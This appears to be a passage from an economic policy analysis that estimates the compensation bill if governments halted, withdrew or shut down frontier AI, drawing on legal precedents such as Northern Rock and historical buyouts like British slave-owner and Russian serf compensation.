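The same researchers' earlier survey gives a rough idea of what those models would be worth. In July 2025, when the best models were much weaker, the average user wanted $98 a month. If the whole increase since then came from better models, sending everyone back to the models of mid-2025 would cost each user $26.50 a month, or $37 billion a year in total, about a fifth of the full loss. This estimate may be too low, because people who have built habits around a better model might now value the old one at less than $98.

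Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much more about having AI than about which company provides it. Only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers stay with a provider for a year, and switching rises when a developer releases a major new model. Consumers would therefore lose little from an order against one developer. If the order covered all frontier developers, they would lose the difference in quality between the banned models and the best permitted ones.

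Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious substitute. The best ones are some months behind the frontier, and many come from China. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI used open models in March 2026. Business use was similarly low, although services that route requests to cheap models showed large recent gains. After a service withdrawal, there would be enough computing power to run open models, since the order would free about half the world's AI chips. But a government worried about dangerous capabilities might also ban the best open models, and customers would lose the closest substitute.

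### What it costs a business to replace a model

In June, customers had little time to prepare. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute and lost access at 9:59 that evening. He received an error message with an instruction to use the older Opus 4.8 instead.

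Replacing the model inside a product that customers rely on takes much longer than switching a personal script to Opus 4.8, which takes seconds. The technology site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70 percent of those replacements took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent took more than a month. In 45 percent of cases, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. PayPal now trains fewer models on its own examples, partly because it has to repeat the training each time it adopts a new model.

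The survey didn't ask about money, but the time can be turned into a cost:

**replacement cost = applications × engineers × weeks × weekly cost of an engineer**

If three engineers at $5,000 a week each take four weeks to replace the model in one application, the work costs $60,000. A company with 20 applications would spend $1.2 million, and replacing the models in a million applications would cost $60 billion. Only the four-week figure is based on evidence, so the real cost could be several times higher or lower.

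A forced replacement would probably be harder than the ones in the survey. Those companies chose when to switch and could go back if the new model didn't work well. After a withdrawal, companies would all need engineers at the same time, would often be moving to a worse model, and would have lost the AI tools that help engineers write code.

Workers might keep some of what they learned from AI. *The Economics of Generative AI* describes a system that suggested answers to less experienced support agents. During outages, agents who had used it still did better than those who never had. But outages are short, and the result may not apply to work where AI does most of the task.

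### What happens to output when building stops

American businesses now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts this investment at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. Stopping the extra building would remove spending worth about 1.2 percent of GDP, though GDP would not necessarily fall by that much.

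The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated a much smaller effect in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy, he found that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or $100 billion a year. The effect is small mainly because of imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. When Amazon buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and GDP stays the same.

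Furman assumed that 75 percent of the extra investment was imported, including about 90 percent of the computers but only 10 percent of the construction. The extra investment was 1.3 percent of GDP, so the part produced domestically was about 0.3 percent of GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) similarly found from the US national accounts for 2025 that AI investment raised demand much more than it raised GDP. Much of the lost production in a halt would therefore be in countries such as Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips and memory.

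Including the stock market boom doubles Furman's estimate, to about 0.6 percent of GDP and an unemployment rate 0.3 percentage points lower. With about 170 million people in the US labour force, that is roughly half a million jobs. If the AI build-out stopped and the share gains disappeared, he estimates that growth would be half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which he says would be nothing like a recession. GDP would then be about $170 billion below its previous path after one year and $250 billion below after two.

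Furman notes that this is only one model. Its equations come from decades of ordinary data, and an order that broke hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts within weeks could cause bankruptcies and a loss of credit that the model may not capture. But some of the people and money would move to other work. In Furman's simulation, the boom pushes up interest rates and holds back housing, so ending it would help home builders. Builders of factories, offices and warehouses might also regain work, since spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power, adjusted for construction costs, fell 13 percent over the past year. Carollo and colleagues found that price rises for memory chips and software had been large enough to raise inflation, so buyers of phones and computers would gain from a halt.

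Waiting would make a halt more disruptive. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the building boom will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. If a government halted the boom partway through, investors could put their unspent money into something else, so the full $10 trillion wouldn't be lost.

The developers themselves employ few people. In May, Epoch AI estimated yearly revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. If those ratios still hold, the two companies together have about 12,500 employees.

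### Who owns the shares, and what they would stop buying

Anthropic's founders, employees, early investors and business partners own most of the company. Ordinary savers have much more money in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta than in Anthropic, because those five companies make up a large part of most index funds. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

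More than half of American families own shares, mostly through funds and retirement accounts, but the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all household-owned shares. Pension funds, insurers and foreign investors own much of the stock that households don't. If McCluskey is right that a pause would cut share prices by 27.8 percent, a pension fund with half its money in American shares would lose about 14 percent of its assets. In a traditional pension plan, the employer has to cover a shortfall, so taxpayers would have to cover it for public employees. Workers with individual retirement accounts would bear the loss themselves.

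Households spend less when their shares lose value. Bivens's *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* assumes that each dollar of lost share wealth reduces household spending by about two cents. In his example, share prices fall by a quarter, households lose $10 trillion, and spending falls by $200 billion, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. This implies that households hold about $40 trillion of shares. If so, the immediate fall in share prices that McCluskey expects would reduce spending by about $220 billion a year, and the smaller fall he expects after a year would reduce it by about $140 billion. The effect could be weaker at first, because households adjust their spending slowly.

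Adding this drop in spending to Furman's total would count the effect of share prices twice. Shareholders would have less reason to cut back if the government paid them for most of their losses, although taxpayers might spend less if they expected higher taxes.

### Which losses last

| Loss after a service withdrawal | Size | Duration | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to US consumers | $37–183bn a year | As long as the ban, but smaller as permitted models improve | How good the permitted models are |
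| Replacing models in business software | About $60,000 per application | One-off, over several months | Number of applications and engineers needed |
| US output, from less building and lower share prices | About $170bn below trend after one year, $250bn after two | Probably fades over several years | Whether lenders and suppliers fail |
| Productivity that AI would have added | Small now, possibly trillions a year by 2030 | Grows for as long as the ban lasts | How fast AI would have improved |

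The last row could be larger than all the others combined, and is the least certain. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on productivity and jobs so far, so removing AI today would reduce output only slightly. The loss would come from forgone growth, and a training halt would cause much of it even with existing models still in service.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic's research institute, models three possible futures. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030. In the middle scenario, which matches the typical answer in the study's survey of American adults, GDP rises by 8 percent by 2030. If AI were responsible for that whole rise, a ban would cost about $2.7 trillion a year by then. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, but nearly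 one in five people who do cognitive work are unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. A withdrawal would prevent that growth but also spare many workers those losses.

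## Deciding what owners are owed and adding up the bill

A government that withdraws frontier AI has to decide how much of the loss to repay, within whatever limits the courts set. For a service withdrawal, that decision alone could put the bill anywhere from nothing to more than $5 trillion.

### What each standard of payment does to the sum

The cheapest standard is to pay owners nothing. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. In 1881 the state banned brewing, and the building was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose, so the ban stranded at least $7,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because the state had only stopped a use it considered harmful and Mugler could still sell the building or use it for something else. The court said it made no difference that brewing had been legal when he built it.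 In January 1886, the federal circuit court in Kansas had ruled the other way in *State v. Walruff and Others*, over a brewery worth $50,000 for beer and at most $5,000 otherwise. Under the Mugler rule, that owner would bear the whole loss of at least $45,000.

If the same rule applied to a service withdrawal, AI owners would keep the salvage value of their data centres and chips, $375 billion to $650 billion, and the government would pay nothing. Taking over the companies, however, might cost the government a great deal. In June, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argued that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take stock in AI companies without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" for property the government takes.

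A second possible standard pays for physical property but not the business. In 1917 the US government took 440 acres in Maryland for a weapons testing ground from owners who grew and canned a special grade of corn. The testing ground also took up the other land suited to that corn, so the owners couldn't restart the business elsewhere. The government paid $76,000 for the land and improvements, and the owners sued for another $100,000 for the business. A War Department representative had publicly promised to cover such losses, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the owners in *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), leaving them with 43 percent of what they claimed to have lost.

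Under that standard, a service withdrawal would cost roughly $500 billion to $825 billion, nearly all of it to compensate the companies that own the data centres and chips. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so it would receive very little for a business that investors valued at $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

Goodwill is what a business is worth beyond its physical property, for example because customers keep coming back. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha from November 1942 to March 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes. A jury awarded the owners $70,000 a year in rent, or $252,000 in total, plus $45,776 for damage to the plant. The owners also wanted payment for the customers they had lost. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), five of the nine US Supreme Court judges agreed that the government owed something for that loss and sent the case back to a lower court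 to work out how much.

The majority limited the payment to what the customers would have been worth during the Army's stay. That limit would greatly reduce the payment for a short withdrawal. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic makes an adjusted operating profit of about $7.5 billion a year. If the government paid only for the profit lost during a two-year service withdrawal, it would owe Anthropic about $15 billion, or around 1 percent of the company's value. Anthropic would argue that its profits were about to grow and that customers might never return.

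Data centres would be less of a bargain. The laundry's rent had to cover normal depreciation and a return on the owners' investment, and Epoch AI's yearly cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt covers much the same things. Without running costs, that measure puts the cost of a compute shutdown at $220 billion to $300 billion a year. But the Supreme Court's test was the rent the owner could probably have obtained. At the rents in the Carnegie model, which fall 30 percent a year, two years of shutdown would cost about as much as rebuilding every site.

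The most generous standard would pay owners for the full fall in market value, including the profits investors expect from models and chips nobody has made yet. A government could also pay a fixed share of any of these sums. Legislators would have to weigh the cooperation a generous standard could win from owners against its higher cost and the risk that it would encourage companies to build more.

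### Why the valuation date matters

A law that promises owners market value must specify the valuation date. Anthropic's share price shows how much that choice matters. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reported a debut valuation of $1.5 trillion, which matches the $83 offering price multiplied by the fully diluted share count. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that trading opened at $111.50, which briefly put the company's value above $2 trillion. The fully diluted value rose by about $870 billion from its low on November 25 to December 3.

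Those were ordinary market swings, but if officials withdraw AI because of a danger the public already knows about, investors will have marked the shares down before the order arrives. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion if there were no chance of a withdrawal, and nothing after one. If investors think the chance is 40 percent and expect no compensation, they will pay about $60 billion for the 60 percent chance of keeping $100 billion. A government that then paid the last market price would save $40 billion.

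The saving depends on what investors expect to receive, though. If they are confident of getting the last market price in full, an order costs them nothing, and the price stays near $100 billion however likely the order becomes. If they expect half the last price, P, then:

**P = 60% × $100 billion + 40% × ½P**

This gives a price of $75 billion, of which the government pays half, or $37.5 billion. Owners who were promised "half the market price" would therefore receive only three-eighths of what the company was worth before anyone feared an order, so they would ask for an earlier valuation date.

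Owners would have a good argument that the price they are paid should not reflect fear of the order. When governments buy land for a road, courts usually ignore any fall in price that the plan caused, because otherwise a government could announce a plan, wait, and buy cheaply. But some of the fall in an AI company's price might have other causes. If its model had caused a disaster, customers would leave and victims would sue whether or not the government stepped in. A fair valuation would leave owners with that part of the loss and compensate them for the part caused by fear of the order. In practice, nobody could separate the two very precisely, particularly if news of the disaster and the order came out in the same week.

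A market crash would also reduce the bill. In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed public ownership if investors lose faith in the two developers. A government that waited for that would buy after most of the value had gone. If prices fell by 40 percent, the cost of buying the two companies would drop from $2.4–2.9 trillion to $1.4–1.7 trillion.

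A bill based on what owners spent depends much less on share prices, but it grows as they build, so a later date makes it larger.

### Northern Rock, valued without its lifeline

A legislature can also tell the valuer what to assume. Because of such assumptions, the shareholders of a British bank with a stock-market value of £379 million received no compensation.

Northern Rock was the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender. Most British banks lent out their customers' deposits, but Northern Rock borrowed much of its money from financial markets and sold bonds backed by its mortgages. In August 2007 it lost both sources of funding. On paper it still owned more than it owed, but it couldn't pay its debts as they came due, and the Bank of England agreed to lend to it. The BBC broke the news on September 13. Over the next few days customers withdrew £4.45 billion, nearly a fifth of the bank's retail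 deposits.

The Bank of England lent to Northern Rock at a premium interest rate, with Northern Rock's assets as security, and the government guaranteed deposits. By the end of 2007 the loans had reached about £27 billion and the guarantees £29 billion. The government looked for a buyer and by mid-February 2008 had two private proposals, but both needed continued public support. It nationalised Northern Rock on February 22. The shares had last traded at 90 pence.

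Parliament promised Northern Rock's shareholders whatever an independent valuer found their shares to be worth. The valuer had to assume that all special state support had been withdrawn, that none would come in future, that the bank couldn't continue as a going concern, and that it was already in administration, a form of insolvency. The Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011) sets out the calculation. The valuer, Andrew Caldwell, supposed that the bank repaid the Bank of England just before nationalisation, for which it would have needed £25.38 billion. It could have used £2.32 billion of cash and government bonds, and would have had to raise the rest by selling mortgages quickly at 85 percent of their book value.

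| £ billion | Actual balance sheet | Effect of repaying the loans | After repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 106.32 | −29.45 | 76.87 |
| Liabilities | 104.69 | −25.38 | 79.31 |
| Surplus or deficit | 1.63 | −4.07 | −2.44 |

The forced sale turned a surplus of £1.63 billion into a deficit of £2.44 billion, so the shares were worth nothing. Any discount above about 7 percent would have wiped out the surplus, and an expert for Harbinger, the investment fund that led the appeal, accepted that 15 percent was reasonable if the bank had to raise the cash at once.

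About 150,000 small shareholders lost their investment, many of them former depositors and employees. Two hedge funds also held nearly 20 percent of the shares. According to the High Court of Justice's *SRM Global Master Fund LP v The Commissioners of Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009), both funds had bought their shares after the Bank of England announced its support, so they knew the bank depended on that support.

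The owners argued that the assumptions guaranteed a value of zero for a bank that was still trading and had more assets than debts. They said the state was charging penal interest on a secured loan, expected to get its money back, and would now keep the bank too. Someone who rescues a perishable cargo, they argued, deserves a reward but not the cargo itself. They blamed regulators for part of the bank's trouble. They pointed out that a year later the government gave two other banks, RBS and HBOS, more than £60 billion of secret support and left their shareholders with something.

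The reply was that the government had no duty to rescue the bank, and that without the rescue there would have been nothing left to value. Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners (2009)* summarises the Court of Appeal's finding that no commercial buyer would take the bank unless the government kept supporting it and bore the risk of default. The Bank of England had lent to protect the financial system, and its governor had said in 1993 that the shareholders of a rescued bank "should, indeed, expect to be penalised". If shareholders could keep value that existed only because of public loans, other banks would take bigger risks and count on a rescue, a problem known as moral hazard.

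The owners lost every time. The Upper Tribunal and the Court of Appeal both upheld the zero valuation, although Brick Court Chambers reports that one of the three appeal judges dissented. Harbinger had argued in the Court of Appeal that the valuer should assume the Bank of England had demanded repayment, but not that it had been repaid. In *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the owners' complaint about the valuation assumptions as "manifestly ill-founded", though it noted that taking property without any payment is normally justified only in exceptional circumstances. *Right to Property and Bank Nationalizations* criticises the European court for deferring completely to the government and for treating people who had lost their savings the same way as investment funds.

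Later events gave the owners some support. According to UK Asset Resolution, the state company that held the old loans, taxpayers had recovered their £21.7 billion interest in full by April 2019. In 2021 the government sold the last of the loans, together with those of another failed bank, for about £5 billion. UKGI's *UK Asset Resolution* describes the taxpayer as "fully repaid". The UK Shareholders' Association's *Government announces final disposal of NRAM for a substantial profit* (2021) quotes the shareholders' campaigner Dennis Grainger as saying that the profit came at the expense of small shareholders. But a profit was far from certain, and the National Audit Office had earlier warned in *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* of a final net cost of about £2 billion. The mortgages paid off because the government could wait more than a decade, while the bank couldn't have waited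 a month without public money.

A law on AI could copy this method by telling the valuer to assume that nobody may lawfully sell access to frontier models. Anthropic would then be worth little more than its cash. But that would stretch the precedent a long way, because the British assumptions removed help that the government had given, whereas this one would remove the company's permission to trade. Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash and doesn't depend on public loans. The Northern Rock rule would fit much better if AI companies had already needed a bailout. If the government had guaranteed a struggling developer's computing contracts, for example, it could reasonably refuse to pay for any value that depended on the guarantee.

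### Counting each dollar once

Once the government has chosen a standard, the estimator can add up the losses by counting either assets, such as data centres, chips and models, or claims, meaning the shares and debt of the companies that own those assets. Adding the two totals together would count the same value twice, because a company's enterprise value already includes the data centres and contracts that are expected to generate its profits.

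An invented example shows how easily the total can go wrong. A cloud company has built a data centre for $100 million, $60 million of it borrowed. It rents the data centre to a developer, whose promised payments are worth $120 million today. It has ordered another $30 million of chips from a chip maker. Investors value the developer at $200 million and the chip maker at $180 million. They value the cloud company, including its debt, at $170 million, of which $150 million is for the data centre business and $20 million is for the tenth of the developer's shares that it owns.

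After a service withdrawal, the developer is worth nothing, the chip maker is worth half what it was, and the cloud company can sell the data centre for $40 million. All three then claim compensation from the government.

| Claim | Amount claimed | Amount to count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fall in value | $200m | $200m | |
| Developer's unpaid rent | $120m | $0 | The cloud company's value includes this rent |
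| Cloud company's lost rent | $120m | $0 | Same rent |
| Cloud company's stranded data centre | $60m | $0 | Already in the fall in its value |
| Cloud company's fall in value | $130m | $110m | $20m is its shares in the developer |
| Lenders' unpaid debt | $20m | $0 | The cloud company's value includes its debt |
| Chip maker's cancelled order | $30m | $0 | Already in the fall in its value |
| Chip maker's fall in value | $90m | $90m | |
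| **Total** | **$770m** | **$400m** | |

The claims add up to nearly twice the real loss because they overlap. Each claimant really has lost what it says, so the overlap appears only when someone compares the claims.

If the estimator counts assets instead, the data centre's loss is $60 million. If the developer had spent $10 million on its current model and the chip maker had spent $5 million on the unfinished order, the total would be $75 million. Both $75 million and $400 million are correct, and the $325 million difference is profit that investors expected. Adding the two totals to get $475 million would be a mistake.

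The laundry case had a similar problem. The laundry earned about $39,400 a year, and its owners said the physical property was worth $650,000. The government's lawyers argued that this return, about 6 percent, was too low to leave any value for goodwill. But one of the government's experts had valued the property at only $455,000. A 6 percent return on that is $27,300, which leaves about $12,000 a year that goodwill might explain. A higher valuation of the physical property therefore leaves less income to attribute to goodwill. The US Supreme Court warned that adding goodwill to a site valued at its original cost could count the advantages of its location twice.

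### The inputs

The totals below are worldwide. They use values from the end of November 2026 and assume that the withdrawal is permanent and that every country with large data centres takes part.

On the cost basis, owners get back what they spent, less depreciation and salvage value. The earlier estimates cover data centres, half-built sites and chips, including those their makers still hold. Developers would also want to recover the cost of their existing models. Anthropic and OpenAI spend $85 billion to $100 billion a year on computing, roughly half of it on developing models. The other three large developers used about as much computing as those two at the end of 2025, so all five together may spend $90 billion to $100 billion a year on development. If a model stays useful for about a year, half of that spending, or about $45 billion, is still undepreciated on an average day.

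| Cost basis, $ billion | Training halt | Service withdrawal | Compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | 90–215 | 450–725 | 890–1,000 |
| Half-built sites | 0–15 | 35–75 | 95–125 |
| Makers' unsold chips | 5–10 | 15–25 | 25–30 |
| Existing models | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| **Total** | **95–240** | **545–870** | **1,055–1,200** |

The market basis counts the claims of developers and data-centre owners, because the order takes their property out of use. The five American hyperscalers own about $780 billion of the world's $1.1 trillion of AI data centres and chips, and the table scales up their losses to cover the other owners. It values the hyperscalers' computing businesses directly rather than from their share prices, so Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic are counted only once.

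The table leaves Nvidia out of the market basis because no order would forbid the company from selling chips, and most of its loss would be profit it had hoped to make. The full-loss basis, which also covers losses that no government would normally repay, includes Nvidia.

Some of those losses continue for as long as the ban does, so the estimate needs a cutoff. The table includes five years of lost value to American consumers, discounted at 8 percent, which comes to about four times the yearly loss. After a compute shutdown, people could still run small models on their own computers, so the low figure for that case is half the value of all AI tools. The table puts the cost of replacing models in business software at $60 billion and allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

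The estimates of workers' losses are based on Furman's estimate of lost output. American output would fall short by about $300 billion over the first two years, and by about $670 billion in total if the gap then closed over three more years. Workers receive around 60 percent of national income, and most of the rest is profit that company values already include, so the high estimate is 60 percent of the total shortfall, or about $400 billion. The low estimate, $90 billion, covers only the first two years and leaves out the half of the effect that comes from falling share prices. Both estimates are halved for a training halt.

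| $ trillion | Training halt | Service withdrawal | Compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.2–2.2 | 2.2–2.9 | 2.2–2.9 |
| Five hyperscalers' AI computing | 0.1–0.8 | 0.3–1.8 | 0.6–2.0 |
| Other owners' AI computing | 0.0–0.3 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Half-built sites and makers' unsold chips | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1–0.2 |
| **Market basis** | **1.3–3.3** | **2.7–5.5** | **3.2–5.9** |
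| Nvidia | 1.0–2.0 | 2.0–2.7 | 3.1–3.4 |
| US consumers | 0.0 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Replacing models in software | 0.0 | 0.0–0.2 | 0.0–0.2 |
| US workers' pay | 0.0–0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.4 |
| **Full-loss basis** | **2.3–5.5** | **4.9–9.5** | **6.8–10.6** |

### The totals

| | Cost basis | Market basis | Full-loss basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | $0.1–0.24tn | $1.3–3.3tn | $2.3–5.5tn |
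| Service withdrawal | $0.55–0.87tn | $2.7–5.5tn | $4.9–9.5tn |
| Compute shutdown | $1.1–1.2tn | $3.2–5.9tn | $6.8–10.6tn |

The columns overlap, so nobody should add them together. Each one is a different answer to what the loss is.

A training halt is cheap on the cost basis because the chips stay in use, but on the market basis, which includes expected growth, it costs about half as much as a service withdrawal. The market figure for a halt is more than ten times the cost figure, so the government could face its fiercest dispute over the standard of payment in the mildest scope.

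The United States would pay almost all of the market-basis bill if each country paid its own companies, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the five hyperscalers are American. On the cost basis, each country might instead pay for the sites within its borders. The American share would then be about 72 percent, or $390 billion to $630 billion for a service withdrawal.

Even the top figures in the market and full-loss columns are probably too low. They leave out Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers, and much of the value of Google's, Meta's and SpaceX's own models. They also leave out Chinese developers, whose $12 billion in yearly sales would add $300 billion at OpenAI's ratio of value to revenue. Neither column counts consumers outside the US, where most AI users live. The full-loss column also omits the growth that better AI might have brought.

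### Which assumptions move the totals most

On the cost basis, the largest uncertainty is the price of used computing after the order. For a service withdrawal, the low and high totals differ by $325 billion, and about $275 billion of that depends on whether hardware keeps 25 or 50 percent of its value and buildings keep 50 or 75 percent. The estimate would improve with better evidence on how much more computing biology labs, advertisers and smaller AI companies would use if it became much cheaper.

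On the market basis, the largest uncertainty is whether the government pays data-centre owners for expected profits as well as for what they built. This accounts for $1.8 trillion of the $2.8 trillion gap for a service withdrawal. That figure comes from the Carnegie model and depends on a shortage of computing that may not last, so it is more doubtful than most of the other inputs.

The next source of uncertainty is the valuation date, because AI shares move so much from week to week. When investors are optimistic about AI, they pay more for developers, data centres and chip makers at the same time, so the high figures tend to coincide and this uncertainty doesn't cancel out against the others.

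On the full-loss basis, Nvidia's loss is larger than those of all the consumers, workers and business customers in the table combined. Leaving Nvidia out would reduce the total for a service withdrawal by $2.0 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

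## Comparing the bill with the largest past compensation packages

Governments have made very large payments before, and these help put a bill of several trillion dollars in perspective. Some paid owners to give up an activity or a right, as Britain did when it abolished slavery. Some bought whole industries and kept running them. Others supported companies through a crisis, usually with loans or by buying shares.

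The table shows what each government paid out before recovering any money. It expresses each sum as a share of the country's annual GDP and of its annual central government spending, so that the sums can be compared.

| Kind | Package | Money of the day | Share of GDP | Share of a year's spending | What the state got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | Britain, slave owners, 1833 | £20m | 4–5% | 40% | Nothing |
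| Ending | Russia, serf owners' land, from 1861 | 734m roubles by 1880 | 13–18% | 100–180% | Yearly repayments from former serfs |
| Ending | Japan, samurai stipends, 1873–76 | 210m yen | Nearly 50% | About 350% | An end to the stipends |
| Ending | US, tobacco quotas, 2004 | $9.6bn | 0.08% | 0.4% | All of it, from a levy on tobacco companies |
| Ending | Germany, nuclear and lignite plants, 2020–21 | €6.8bn | 0.2% | 1% | Nothing |
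| Takeover | Britain, nationalisations, 1946–51 | About £2.6bn | About 20% | About 80% | The industries |
| Rescue | US, Troubled Asset Relief Program, 2008 | $444bn | 3.0% | 15% | All but $31bn |
| Rescue | US, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | $191bn | 1.3% | 6% | $301bn in dividends, and a stake worth $375bn |
| Rescue | US, Paycheck Protection Program, 2020 | $800bn | 3.7% | 12% | About 5% |

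The American figures are the most reliable. Congress authorised $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which supported banks, insurers, carmakers and homeowners, but the Congressional Budget Office (2024) found that the Treasury paid out only $444 billion. FHFA (2023) records what the mortgage companies it regulates, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, drew from the Treasury. The tobacco buyout ended a system in which farmers needed a quota, the right to sell a fixed amount, to grow the crop. *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach, 2005) puts the compensation at $9.6 billion. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center adds $0.5 billion for losses on stored tobacco, but that money went to the Department of Agriculture rather than to owners.

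HM Treasury (2020) puts Britain's £20 million payment in 1833 at about 40 percent of that year's government spending, which implies total spending of £50 million. The Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group, puts the payment at about 5 percent of GDP. Bond Vigilantes' *The 2nd largest bailout in British history and its economic effects*, an investors' blog post, reports that half of government spending in 1835 went on the national debt, which was 155 percent of GDP. As a rough check, half of £50 million would service a debt of about £710 million at an interest rate of 3.5 percent. That implies GDP of about £460 million, which would make the payment 4.3 percent of GDP.

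The German and British takeover figures are rounded sums of many settlements. Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion to owners of nuclear plants and €4.35 billion to companies that burn brown coal.

### The four largest packages

Samurai were the hereditary warriors who ruled Japan until 1868. They made up about 5 percent of the population, and their stipends took between a quarter and a third of government spending in the 1870s. In 1876, the government forced the remaining samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds worth 173.9 million yen (Basco and Tang 2023, *The Samurai Bond*). Earlier voluntary exchanges bring the total to 210 million yen, nearly half of national income. The samurai with the largest stipends received bonds that paid only a quarter of their old income, while the poorest kept nearly all of theirs. Samurai rioted, and some joined a failed rebellion in 1877.

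The Japanese government saved money on the exchange. Its yearly payments fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after 1876, and by 1906 it had redeemed all the bonds issued in 1876. The largest package in the table was therefore a forced cut to a debt the state already owed. Compensating AI owners would create a new debt, so Japan's experience is very weak evidence about whether a government could afford it.

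Basco and Tang also put the bonds at six times government revenue, which looks too high. That ratio implies revenue of only 35 million yen. If stipends took a quarter to a third of a budget that size, they would have cost 9 million to 12 million yen a year, less than the government paid after replacing them with bonds to save money. Japanese budgets of the time were nearer 60 million yen, which makes the bonds worth about three and a half years of spending.

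Britain's Labour government bought the Bank of England, the coal mines, the railways, the electricity and gas industries and much of the steel industry between 1946 and 1951. It paid the owners about £2.6 billion, mostly in government-backed stock. Railway shareholders received roughly the stock-market value of their shares, while a tribunal valued the collieries by the profits they were expected to keep making. Local councils that owned gas and electricity works were relieved of the works' debts but received little else. The state acquired businesses with paying customers, whereas a government that carried out a service withdrawal would be buying businesses it had just closed.

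Russia's payments came closer to compensation for a ban. Serfs, peasants who belonged to a landowner's estate, made up 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia in 1858. According to *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017), serfs received their personal freedom in 1861, but the transfer of land to them took more than twenty years. Officials set the price of the land by dividing the serfs' yearly dues by 6 percent, so a village that owed 60 roubles a year had to pay 1,000 roubles. In many places the dues were higher than the land alone would have earned, so the price also covered some of the labour that the landlords had lost.

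The state paid the landlords most of this price and collected it from the former serfs. *Крестьянская реформа в России 1861 г* (Каленюк, 2009) reports that the state had approved 734 million roubles by 1880. It kept 300 million of that to settle landlords' debts to state banks and issued the other 434 million in interest-bearing securities. Broadberry and Korchmina's supplement to *Catching-Up and Falling Behind* (2024) estimates Russian GDP at 4,164 million roubles a year in the 1860s and 5,790 million in the 1870s. The 734 million was therefore 18 percent of a year's GDP in the 1860s, or 13 percent in the 1870s. Annual state budgets ran from about 400 million to 700 million roubles over the same years.

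Former serfs owed 6 percent of the loan every year for 49 years, a total of nearly three times what the state had advanced. According to Moon's *The Abolition of Serfdom in Russia*, the payments ended in 1907, before most villages had finished paying. Many couldn't keep up, and by 1875 unpaid taxes had reached about 23 million roubles. The Russian state could afford such a large package mainly because it passed the cost on to the former serfs.

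Britain also made the people it freed bear part of the cost. The 1833 act freed more than 800,000 enslaved people and paid their owners £20 million, or about £25 for each person, but gave the freed people no money. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) notes that they had to work for their former masters without pay for up to six more years.

Officials based the British payments on slave sales between 1822 and 1830, which put the total value at about £45 million, so the cash covered about 44 percent. Prices varied between colonies, and owners received about £32 per person at the Cape of Good Hope but £21 in Barbados. Parliament used prices from several years before the 1833 act, which kept fear of abolition that year from lowering the valuation, though the campaign against slavery had probably affected some of the earlier prices. A law on AI could average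 past share prices in the same way, but Anthropic's shares have traded only since November.

### Why different methods rank the packages differently

The simplest way to update the £20 million is to adjust it for inflation. Anson and Bennett did this with the Bank of England's calculator and got £1.96 billion in August 2022 prices. Inflation since then raises that to about £2.3 billion. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $3 billion, less than Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI for one month of computing.

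Adjusting for inflation leaves out economic growth. Britain's GDP is now roughly £3.1 trillion, and 5 percent of that is £155 billion, or about $205 billion. This is nearly 70 times the inflation-adjusted figure, because Britain has far more people than in 1833 and each produces much more.

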